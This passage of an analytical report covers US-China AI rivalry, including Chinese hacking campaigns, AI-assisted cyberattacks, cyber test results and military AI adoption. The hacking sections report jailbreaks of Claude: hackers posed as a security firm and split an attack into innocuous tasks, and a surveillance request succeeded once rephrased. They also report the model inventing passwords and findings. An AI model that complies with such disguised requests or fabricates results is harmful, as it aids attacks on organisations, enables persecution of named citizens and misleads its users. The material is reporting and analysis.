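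The jury saw the evidence and heard Ding's defence, which hasn't happened with any of the distillation claims. To convict him of economic espionage, it had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled, but not that the government had asked him to do it. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China build computing infrastructure at an international level.

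The verdict establishes what Ding did but does little to explain how Chinese models became so good. The files were about data centres, not a model, and nothing in the verdict links them to DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other leading laboratory.

Stealing a frontier model's weights (its parameters) would be more serious. The thief would get the model's full performance at once and could remove its safeguards. The thief could also read all its probabilities, which would make the original form of distillation possible. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of Chinese hackers or spies stealing the weights of a leading closed American model.

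That is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled thief would leave few signs and a victim might not report the theft. Weights do sometimes leak, as in March 2023, when someone posted those of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved researchers. But the accusations of 2026 are about outputs, so a politician who says that China "stole" Claude or ChatGPT is claiming something the accusers have not alleged.

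### What Washington has proposed

Most proposals for punishing the laboratories start with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Just Security recommends first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to it. If they carried on, the president would restrict their use of American cloud services and penalise individual executives and resellers. He would freeze the companies' assets and bar Americans from dealing with them only after those steps. Each step would have clear conditions for lifting it, since the aim is to change the companies' behaviour.

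The House bill would create some of the same powers. The government would have 180 days to identify and publicly list the organisations responsible, and the president could then impose sanctions but wouldn't have to. The bill's most useful provision may be the required assessment, which Just Security expects to include findings on how much each laboratory depends on distillation. The September advisory didn't include such findings.

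The administration has threatened more action than it has taken. A panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the administration had still not listed any company over distillation.

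American companies have tightened their defences. Anthropic now asks some suspicious users to prove their identity, and has made it harder to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning. Companies could do more by sharing information about fraudulent accounts, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about competition law has limited this. The agencies also advised companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected copiers. The Next Web objected that some of those suspects would be ordinary customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why.

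Lambert doubts that anyone can stop distillation completely while companies sell access to their models, and he expects limits on chips to have far more effect. Anthropic wants to limit both distillation and chips, and argues that copying at this scale itself requires advanced chips. The Entity List alone seems to achieve little, judging by Zhipu. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, but about a year and a half later Zhipu was still sending Claude around 200,000 requests a day, by Anthropic's count.

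## Chinese hacking and what AI adds to it

AI played no known part in the two hacking campaigns that have most shaped Western views of China. In Salt Typhoon, hackers spied on telephone networks. In Volt Typhoon, hackers gained hidden access to power, water and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a war. Officials often mention these campaigns alongside a newer worry, that Chinese hackers are handing their work over to AI. Some have begun to do so, but the known cases are separate from the two campaigns, mostly involve American models, and were reported mainly by one company.

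### Espionage: Salt Typhoon

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that hackers working for China had broken into several American telecoms companies. The hackers stole customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a few people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information connected with court-ordered requests from American investigators. Call records show who rang whom and when, but not what they said. Beijing could have used these records and the court-ordered material to learn whom a senior official relied on, and perhaps which suspected spies the FBI was watching.

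SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) lists AT&T, Verizon, Charter, Windstream and the satellite company Viasat among hundreds of victims. T-Mobile mostly escaped. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues traced the hackers to a system in a data centre near Seattle and physically cut the cable.

The fullest official account is NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), the advisory that agencies from 13 countries signed. It dates the activity to at least 2021, about three years before the public heard of it. The hackers also targeted government, transport, hotel and military networks. The agencies wrote that combined data from phone companies, hotels and transport could let Chinese intelligence follow a person's communications and movements around the world. When the advisory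 came out, the FBI said the campaign had targeted more than 200 American companies and reached 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025).

The hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, including one from 2018 in Cisco equipment. The agencies had not seen them use a zero-day, a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. But they said they often lacked information on how the hackers had first got in, so they can't rule zero-days out. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was told in 2022 that the state of telecoms security was "perilous".

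The agencies linked the campaign to at least three Chinese companies, which they said supplied cyber products and services to units of the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The US Treasury had already sanctioned one of the three in January 2025 (Decipher, 2025). The advisory gives network operators plenty of detail for finding the intrusions, but almost nothing that would let an outsider check the campaign's link to the companies or the companies' link to the state. China denies involvement. The number of governments that signed the advisory and the choice of targets make the attribution convincing, although the public has to trust the agencies about the links to the companies and the state.

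The campaign seems to be continuing. In February 2026 a senior FBI cyber official, Michael Machtinger, said that Salt Typhoon still posed a broad threat to government and business (Johnson, 2026, *FBI*). In August a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms companies still had equipment, data centre space or network connections in the United States, despite years of federal restrictions. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that one of the companies' networks appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. That is a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence that the company helped, because internet traffic passes through many networks whose owners don't know what it is for.

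### Pre-positioning: Volt Typhoon

The main document on Volt Typhoon is CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which the agency published in February 2024 with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies. It confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam, a Pacific island with major American bases. In some networks the hackers had kept access for at least five years. Once inside, they stole administrators' passwords, used tools already on the victims' computers and rarely used malware, which made them hard to tell from ordinary staff.

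The American agencies judged with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to move from office networks to the systems that control physical equipment, in order to disrupt those systems. The agencies inferred this from the hackers' behaviour. Many of the victims held little that a spy would want. The hackers took passwords but not much else, then stopped their activity and came back later to check that the passwords still worked. In one organisation they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. In another they reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

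Preparation for sabotage explains this pattern better than spying does, but the pattern doesn't show that Beijing has decided to attack. On that point, the advisory says only that the agencies were "concerned about the potential" for disruption in a crisis. A government may want the option of sabotage long before it plans to use it, and China isn't alone in this. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid.

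China has denied responsibility. In 2024 its national computer virus centre published reports claiming that American agencies had invented the Volt Typhoon story and that the traces belonged to a ransomware gang. This doesn't fit the evidence well, since ransomware gangs extort money and the intruders spent five years in a water company's network without asking for any. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had made remarks that most of the American delegation took as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan. The remarks were ambiguous and no transcript is public, but if the Americans understood them correctly, they are the best evidence of what the access was for.

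American officials and private investigators disagree about what has happened since. In July 2025 Kristina Walter of the NSA said of the hackers, "The good news is, they really failed," according to The Record's *NSA*. She said the agencies had found them, worked out their methods and taught companies to look for them. Brett Leatherman, an FBI official, said the publicity had forced the hackers to pull back and abandon methods that had worked. But in February 2026 Dragos, which investigates attacks on industrial systems, reported that Volt Typhoon had kept breaking into American utilities throughout 2025. Its chief executive, Rob Lee, said there were compromised sites in the US and other NATO countries that "we will never find", according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*.

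The NSA has an interest in showing that its work succeeded, and Dragos has an interest in saying the threat continues, because it sells protection to utilities. Dragos has better evidence on whether the hackers are still active, because it has worked inside the victims' networks and its report is more recent. ODNI's 2026 assessment also says that China continues to pre-position. Nobody knows how many sites remain compromised. Lee is pessimistic because, although large electricity companies can find these intruders, many small water utilities never will.

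Dragos also found that the hackers had become more interested in the machinery itself. In 2025 they interacted directly with devices connected to control networks and stole sensor and operating data, which would help someone plan a precise attack. A second group broke into utilities and passed its access on to Volt Typhoon, a division of labour that suggests an organised effort.

Espionage and pre-positioning call for different responses. Most governments spy on each other's officials, and the usual response to espionage like Salt Typhoon is better security and perhaps some spying in return. Pre-positioning, such as hidden access to a town's water supply, puts civilians at risk and could make a crisis more dangerous. But the same access can serve both purposes. Hackers who control a telephone company's routers to copy calls could also switch the routers off.

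### The operation Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic disclosed the best-known case of Chinese hackers using AI in November 2025. It said that a group, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers themselves chose the targets and built the software that directed the attack. They told Claude that it was working for a security company on a legitimate test, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

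Claude then searched the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the data it found. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the theft of data. The hackers got into only a few of the targets, as many as four according to The Wall Street Journal. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

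If people did only 10–20% of the work, a team could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks as before. The real gain was probably smaller, because checking takes time and the percentage is based on the number of tasks, not their importance. Choosing a target and deciding whether to go ahead may matter more than hundreds of automated searches.

Many security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would have let other companies look for the same hackers. The hackers had relied largely on ordinary, freely available tools. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often gave other users refusals or misleading answers. Others thought Anthropic was marketing itself or seeking regulation that would hurt smaller competitors.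 Anthropic also first reported that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The complaint about missing evidence is still fair, because outsiders can't verify the attribution to the Chinese state and have only Anthropic's word for it. The charge of marketing is less persuasive, since a company trying to impress customers wouldn't normally advertise that its product had helped spies and invented passwords. Doubts about whether a model could do the work have not lasted. Government tests in 2026 showed models completing much harder attacks with no human help.

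### China-linked cases in 2026

Anthropic described more cases in its September 2026 report. Apart from the copying of its models, it linked eight of them to China.

| Case | What the users did with Claude | Who Anthropic thinks they were |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007 | Hacking aimed at about 50 organisations | Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, two of them students |
| GTG-14010 | Tracked Uyghurs in Syria and tried to recruit informants | A contractor for state security (low confidence) |
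| GTG-14020 | Compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | A government-aligned intelligence operation |
| GTG-14021 | Monitored dissidents and gathered details of protests abroad | People linked to local police and state security |
| GTG-14022 | Wrote daily briefings on dissidents and foreign media | A contractor with government clients (medium confidence) |
| GTG-17001 | Drafted plans for a system to intercept torpedoes | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer |
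| GTG-17002 | Built software for planning attacks on air defences | A defence researcher with links to military institutions |
| GTG-17003 | Studied foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | A defence intelligence writer with a team of three |

Only GTG-10007 was a hacking operation. Its members had a lead AI agent divide the work among many other agents, and saved passwords and target lists so that the agents could pick up where they had left off. One set of agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in network devices and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia.

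Anthropic calls this espionage but doesn't say the Chinese state ordered it. One of the students was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group's automated searches covered foreign governments, but Anthropic says the members' hands-on work focused entirely on victims inside China, which would be strange for a foreign intelligence unit. They could have been contractors, trainees or freelancers hoping to sell what they found. The case is good evidence that a few young people in Changsha could run a large hacking operation with Claude, and weaker evidence about Chinese state hackers. The report lists technical traces for a Russian group and several criminal ones, but none for GTG-10007.

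In the surveillance cases, the links to the state are clearer and the benefit of AI is easier to see. A religious affairs office that once needed several teams of analysts used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month. Someone who spoke no Arabic used it to approach possible informants in Syria in the local dialect, with Claude translating the replies as they arrived. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation. In another case it refused to write a report on "stability maintenance" but complied when the user rephrased the request, naming ten private citizens for police control. None of this required breaking into a computer, but it may matter more to the people listed than any improvement in hacking.

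Other companies have found Chinese groups using AI. In February 2026 Google reported that APT31, a group that American prosecutors have tied to the Ministry of State Security, had used Google's Gemini model to plan tests for weaknesses in specific American targets. The group had also tried a tool that lets a model operate hacking software. In October 2025 the security company Volexity described a China-aligned group whose phishing emails contained mistakes typical of a language model, and OpenAI separately banned accounts with matching activity. Volexity's evidence is more independent because it came from the emails that victims received, and Volexity doesn't sell a model. But writing emails is a much more limited use of AI than running an attack.

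All of these cases involved American models, though the air-defence researcher also ran a model, which Anthropic didn't name, on an internal network. Chinese hackers may use Chinese models too, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can see only what people do with their own products, and a group that runs an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on its own machines leaves no record with any company. Some people who think they are using a Chinese model may actually be using Claude, because DeepSeek and Moonshot were secretly passing customers' requests to it. The evidence does show that American companies' ban on Chinese users has not kept their models away from Chinese hackers and police.

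### How much AI changes

So far, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper rather than creating new ones. Anthropic wrote that all the hacking cases in its September report used methods defenders already knew, such as logging in with stolen passwords and breaking into devices that nobody had updated. The model did work that used to take a team. But some of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

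Speed matters most after a company publishes an update that fixes a software flaw. Hackers can study the fix to learn what the flaw was, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. If a utility installs updates after 30 days and hackers need 25 days to prepare an attack, the utility is exposed for five days. If AI cuts that preparation to one day, the utility is exposed for 29 days, nearly six times as long, even though the hackers are no more skilled.

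Salt Typhoon had considerable success against telecoms companies using flaws that had been public for years, so it had little need for AI to find new ones faster. Volt Typhoon's main strength was staying unnoticed, and an AI agent that sends several requests a second is easier to notice than a patient person. AI might help Volt Typhoon more by increasing the number of targets it can handle, because learning how one small water company's network is laid out takes skilled staff, and there are thousands of these companies.

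AI may also make attribution harder. Investigators used to treat sophisticated tools and careful planning as signs that a state was responsible. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation, after seeing students, criminals and a lone activist run operations that would once have needed a government's resources.

Tests show what the best models can do without restrictions. The AI Security Institute reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December the institute had built a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with proper security and no deliberate way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over this network without help in every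 run they completed, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the institute put the median cost at $168.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, though a model that really succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of managing it. The test conditions matter more:

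- **Safeguards:** The institute switched off the protections that make the public version refuse such work. Ordinary users don't get that version, but anyone who stole the model would.
- **Defenders:** Nobody was watching the network or trying to stop the attack. The test therefore measured whether the models could get in, and not whether they could stay hidden, which is what Volt Typhoon needs.
- **Starting access:** A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, so they may have skipped part of the work.

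Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports less dramatic results. It tested the model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The best models can evidently still fail against well-built targets, though much of the world's infrastructure isn't well built.

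### What a lag of several months means

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best American ones in hacking skill in October 2026. In February the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the American lead means that American models can complete tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. Newer models have exceeded that trend, so the difference could be larger.

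GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, so if the same lag holds, a Chinese model that could take over a network like Zero Energy would appear around March or April 2027. If its developer published the weights, hackers anywhere could run it without safeguards. This is only a projection, and chip shortages could delay such a model. Beijing might also go ahead with its plan to restrict exports of frontier models, which would keep the model from foreign criminals but still leave it available to the Ministry of State Security.

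Chinese hackers don't have to wait for Chinese models to catch up, because they already use American ones through false accounts. The lag still limits them, since all the hacking cases in Anthropic's report involved its weaker models and none involved its strongest, Fable and Mythos, which have stricter safeguards. For now, a Chinese hacker can choose between an older American model, whose owner may notice and close the account, and a Chinese model of roughly similar strength that nobody is monitoring. A state service that cares about secrecy would probably prefer the Chinese one.

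The lag helps defenders only if they use it to find and fix flaws. Software companies with access to the best American models can do this, and some have. A six-month warning does not help a water company whose equipment no longer gets updates from its maker. Some of Salt Typhoon's victims had left a flaw unfixed for at least three years after it became public, so an American lead in AI would have to be very long to protect organisations like these.

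### The official forecasts

The most urgent official warning came in June 2026, when the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) said that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agency heads wrote. They added that adversaries were already using AI, but they didn't say which ones and didn't mention China.

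The agencies' forecast about the models has held up well, although they gave no probabilities or evidence and wanted to alarm the company boards they were addressing. Less than six months later, two models were taking over a network that their predecessor had failed to take over. After that test, the NCSC said that organisations had to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It is much less certain whether the damage from real attacks will grow as fast. The agencies acknowledged in June that their advice was not new, and much of it matches what the NCSC already tells British businesses.

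The NCSC forecast in November that China, Russia and other states would highly likely be using AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. That forecast is more precise but looks cautious, because Russian state hackers already seem to be doing so. One group in Anthropic's September report, which the company links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. The public evidence on China is thinner, but the surveillance cases include daily, scheduled use by government offices. The forecast may therefore come true before 2028, though the exact date will be unclear because the NCSC didn't define "routinely".

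Its other forecast, that a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure will involve "AI-powered malware" by 2028, will be hard to check for a similar reason. The phrase could mean malware that a model helped to write, which must already be common, or the very different danger of malware that makes its own decisions inside the victim's network.

The NCSC also said China was the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. China has both strong models and hackers with long experience of infrastructure. But the most advanced state operation in Anthropic's report was Russian and used Claude, although Russia has no leading AI company.

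### "Most active and persistent", "peer competitor" and "AI-enabled"

ODNI calls China the "most active and persistent" cyber threat. The persistence is about as well established as anything in this field. Hackers stayed in some American networks for five years, and Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon were both still active in 2026, long after the government had exposed them. "Most active" is harder to verify because it requires a comparison with Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the public documents contain no counts by country. Britain's incident totals don't separate the four countries either. China's size makes the ranking plausible. Walter described a "giant ecosystem" of Chinese companies, universities and hacking contests that find ways into foreign networks and pass them to the government, and no other US rival is known to have anything on that scale.

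"Peer competitor", the phrase press reports attributed to the NCSC's Richard Horne, is the hardest of the three to test, because Britain and its allies keep their own abilities secret. There is good evidence of China's patience, numbers and organisation, but mixed evidence of technical brilliance. Volt Typhoon sometimes used zero-days, but the agencies saw none in Salt Typhoon, and Walter thought Chinese contractors had been "overly sloppy". A Chinese company once fought the FBI for a weekend over a network of hijacked devices, apparently without knowing who its opponent was, and destroyed its own equipment when it found out. But hackers who can get in with old flaws have no reason to reveal their best methods, so China can probably do more than these cases show.

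The term "AI-enabled" accurately describes some Chinese surveillance offices, at least one group of Chinese-speaking hackers, and probably the state-sponsored operation of 2025. No public evidence supports applying it to Salt Typhoon or Volt Typhoon, which account for most of the American concern about Chinese hacking. The AI used in nearly all the known cases was American, so these cases don't support the common argument that China's hackers have become more dangerous because Chinese AI has improved.

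## Whether a lead in AI decides economic and military power

A lead of a few months in AI models probably matters little to a country's economy and not much more to its armed forces, because factories and militaries take years to absorb a new technology. It could matter a good deal to the country's spies and hackers, who can exploit a software flaw soon after learning of it. The American lead would matter more if it grew from months to years, and whether it does depends largely on how much AI is speeding up AI research.

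### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) contains the best-developed theory of how a technological lead turns into economic power. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, which are useful in almost every industry, mainly benefit the country that uses them in the most places. Because these benefits arrive late and are widely spread, a country's supply of ordinary engineers matters more than its few best laboratories. The older view, which Ding rejects for these technologies, is that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits while rivals catch up.

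One of his main cases is machine tools, the lathes, drills and milling machines that cut metal parts. British engineers invented many of the important ones. By 1808 a naval workshop in Portsmouth was using them to make pulley blocks for ships, and ten men could do the work of 110. But for decades, few other British factories adopted the method. American gun makers used machine tools to produce parts so alike that a part from one gun would fit another, and by the 1850s the British government was buying American machines for its own rifle factory. The method then spread to American makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars.

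Germany led the most advanced science-based industry of the period and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet by 1913 American output per person was higher than Britain's and well above Germany's. Ding attributes this to America training many mechanical engineers and agreeing on standards for things like screw threads, which made skills and parts from one firm useful in another.

America also had cheap land, plentiful coal and a huge home market, so it might have overtaken Britain anyway. Ding doesn't claim otherwise. In a podcast interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that his book wasn't an overarching explanation of why Britain had earlier become a great power. The book is about the narrower question of how technology drove that rise, assuming it did. The political scientist Daniel Drezner called his contribution to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*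 (2025), a roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues, "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Leaving out politics is a serious flaw in a theory used to predict who will dominate whom, since a country can lose a war long before it benefits from its engineering colleges.

The theory implies that a slightly worse AI model can be worth more to a country if many more people use it. Suppose the best American model saves its users 10% of their working time and the best Chinese model saves 8%. If a fifth of American workers and half of Chinese workers use their own country's model, America saves 2% of its total working time and China saves 4%.

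### Who is adopting AI faster

Nobody has published figures good enough to fill in that calculation. The available ones count different things.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using AI, second half of 2025 (Microsoft) | 28% | About 16% |
| People who have used generative AI, June 2025 (CNNIC) | Not covered | 36.5% |
| Employees using AI at work at least a few times a year, third quarter of 2026 (Gallup) | 53% | Not covered |
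| Employees using AI at work daily, third quarter of 2026 (Gallup) | 16% | Not covered |
| Businesses using AI, late 2026 (Census Bureau) | About 25% | Not covered |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 (International Federation of Robotics) | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |

The 28% figure, which The Cipher Brief took from Stanford University's AI Index, places the United States 24th in the world, far behind Singapore at 61%. Microsoft's estimates put China lower still. But CNNIC, the official body that reports on internet use in China, counted 515 million users of generative AI in the same year, which implies a rate more than twice as high as Microsoft's. Microsoft starts from data on its own products and adjusts for what it can't see, which probably includes most of what people do in Chinese apps. CNNIC surveys people and counts anyone who has used the technology, however rarely. The American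 figures also vary widely, because Gallup's broader count includes people who ask a chatbot a question at work every couple of months, while its daily count does not.

None of the surveys covers AI built into machines. China installed more than eight times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2024. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and use little or no AI, but AI is much easier to introduce in a factory that already has robots, sensors and people who can maintain them. These installations are the strongest evidence for the view of Kyle Chan of Brookings that China will do best in manufacturing while America stays ahead in software.

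Ding himself argued in a 2023 paper, described in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that China is much worse at spreading technology than people usually assume. The paper predates DeepSeek's rise and Beijing's AI adoption targets, so it may be out of date. But the targets don't show how widely AI is used, and officials who have to report 70% usage by 2027 have an incentive to count tools that staff installed but never opened.

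Using AI also doesn't guarantee a benefit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than before.

### Why institutions may set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that in many fields the use of AI lags decades behind invention. They compared AI with electricity, which did little for factories until owners rebuilt them around it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated part of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

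Their example is medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, cutting the search to one year reduces the total from 12 years to nine. A country that kept the old search but halved the length of trials would take eight years. On this argument, a government that wants economic power from AI should work on its regulators, hospitals and training colleges at least as hard as on its leading laboratories.

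People who expect superintelligence reply that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles, by designing better trials or replacing the staff who can't adapt. Kapoor and colleagues object that this treats superintelligence as all-powerful. Their objection seems right about today's systems, but it is harder to be confident about systems that don't exist yet. Software also spreads faster than machine tools did, since a company can start using a new model the day it comes out.

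Even so, a lead of three to seven months in AI models is very short compared with the roughly half a century America took to overtake Britain. The lead would have to last through many ordinary delays in hiring, purchasing and retraining before it affected national income.

### What the Chinese military is buying

The most detailed public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from purchasing records. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analyses 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and institutes with long military ties were among the biggest winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were newer suppliers with no declared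 state ownership. Blacklisting a few well-known defence companies would therefore miss most of these suppliers.

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found military and police buyers asking for DeepSeek's models by name in 2025. Reuters described some of the resulting products that October in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers in Xi'an reported that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. The comparison doesn't measure the quality of the assessments. Reuters couldn't establish whether all of the products it described had been built. The Cipher Brief says the Chinese military is also using DeepSeek to modernise its health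 care.

After a contract is signed, the supplier still has to deliver a system that works. To use it in a war, a military unit needs suitable data, a network that survives jamming, trained operators, and officers who trust the system enough to act on its results. Sam Bresnick read 64 journal articles by Chinese specialists for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), another CSET study, and found worries about data, networks, testing and whether AI could be trusted in combat. Corruption is a further problem. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had once run the military's equipment purchasing, for taking bribes. China also hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have had few chances to find out what fails in combat.

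China could also have more than the records show, because its military doesn't publish its most secret purchases. The Pentagon says the Chinese military's aim is "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI supports planning, intelligence and uncrewed weapons, but an aim is even weaker evidence of a working system than a contract.

American forces have similar difficulties. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was turning prototypes into systems people trusted in operations. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors. Estes also argued that once both sides' models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. If he is right, a country whose models are a few months behind could still be ahead in using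 AI in military operations.

### AI in recent wars

The use of AI in war to guide drones, find targets and speed up decisions is already well documented. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts a drone's radio link to its pilot just before impact, but software that locks on to the target lets the drone finish the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that such software could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed for each hit from six or seven to fewer than two.

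The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the system was wrong about 10% of the time and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg that American forces used image-recognition software to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024.

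These cases are evidence that AI helps armed forces, but only weak evidence that the country with the best general-purpose models will win. Ukraine's guidance software runs on cheap chips in cheap drones, and neither side needed a frontier model to develop such software. Israel had far better technology of every kind than Hamas, yet the war in Gaza lasted two years.

US intelligence agencies seem inconsistent about how much warfare has changed. The technology section of ODNI's 2026 assessment calls the use of AI in targeting and decision-making "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare", but the section on armed conflict says the "fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged". The two statements can both be true if AI changes how armies find and hit targets but not their need for numbers, supplies and intelligence.

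The later section has more detail, and most of it suggests a technical lead is hard to keep. In Ukraine, both sides have devised measures and countermeasures within weeks. ODNI also warns that a country can't keep replacing expensive, advanced weapons in a long war, while some combatants have made up for unsophisticated weapons by producing them in huge numbers. That favours countries with large manufacturing industries, and China has the largest. In a war over Taiwan, an American advantage in AI models might matter less than China's ability to build drones.

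The main exception is hacking, because people can use a better model with little training and without building a factory. Anthropic's view that a government could field a new capability in weeks is much easier to believe here.

### Whether the lead can feed itself

This depends on the lead staying short. If AI is speeding up AI research, an American lead of several months could grow to several years, and then even slow institutions would have time to use it.

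The most striking new evidence is a faster fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining alone. In November 2026 OpenAI published its results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

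AI may not have caused the acceleration. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. This would produce a sudden jump and then a return to slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the acceleration is real, but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is an artefact of the measurement and that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

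Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published his company's loss curve.

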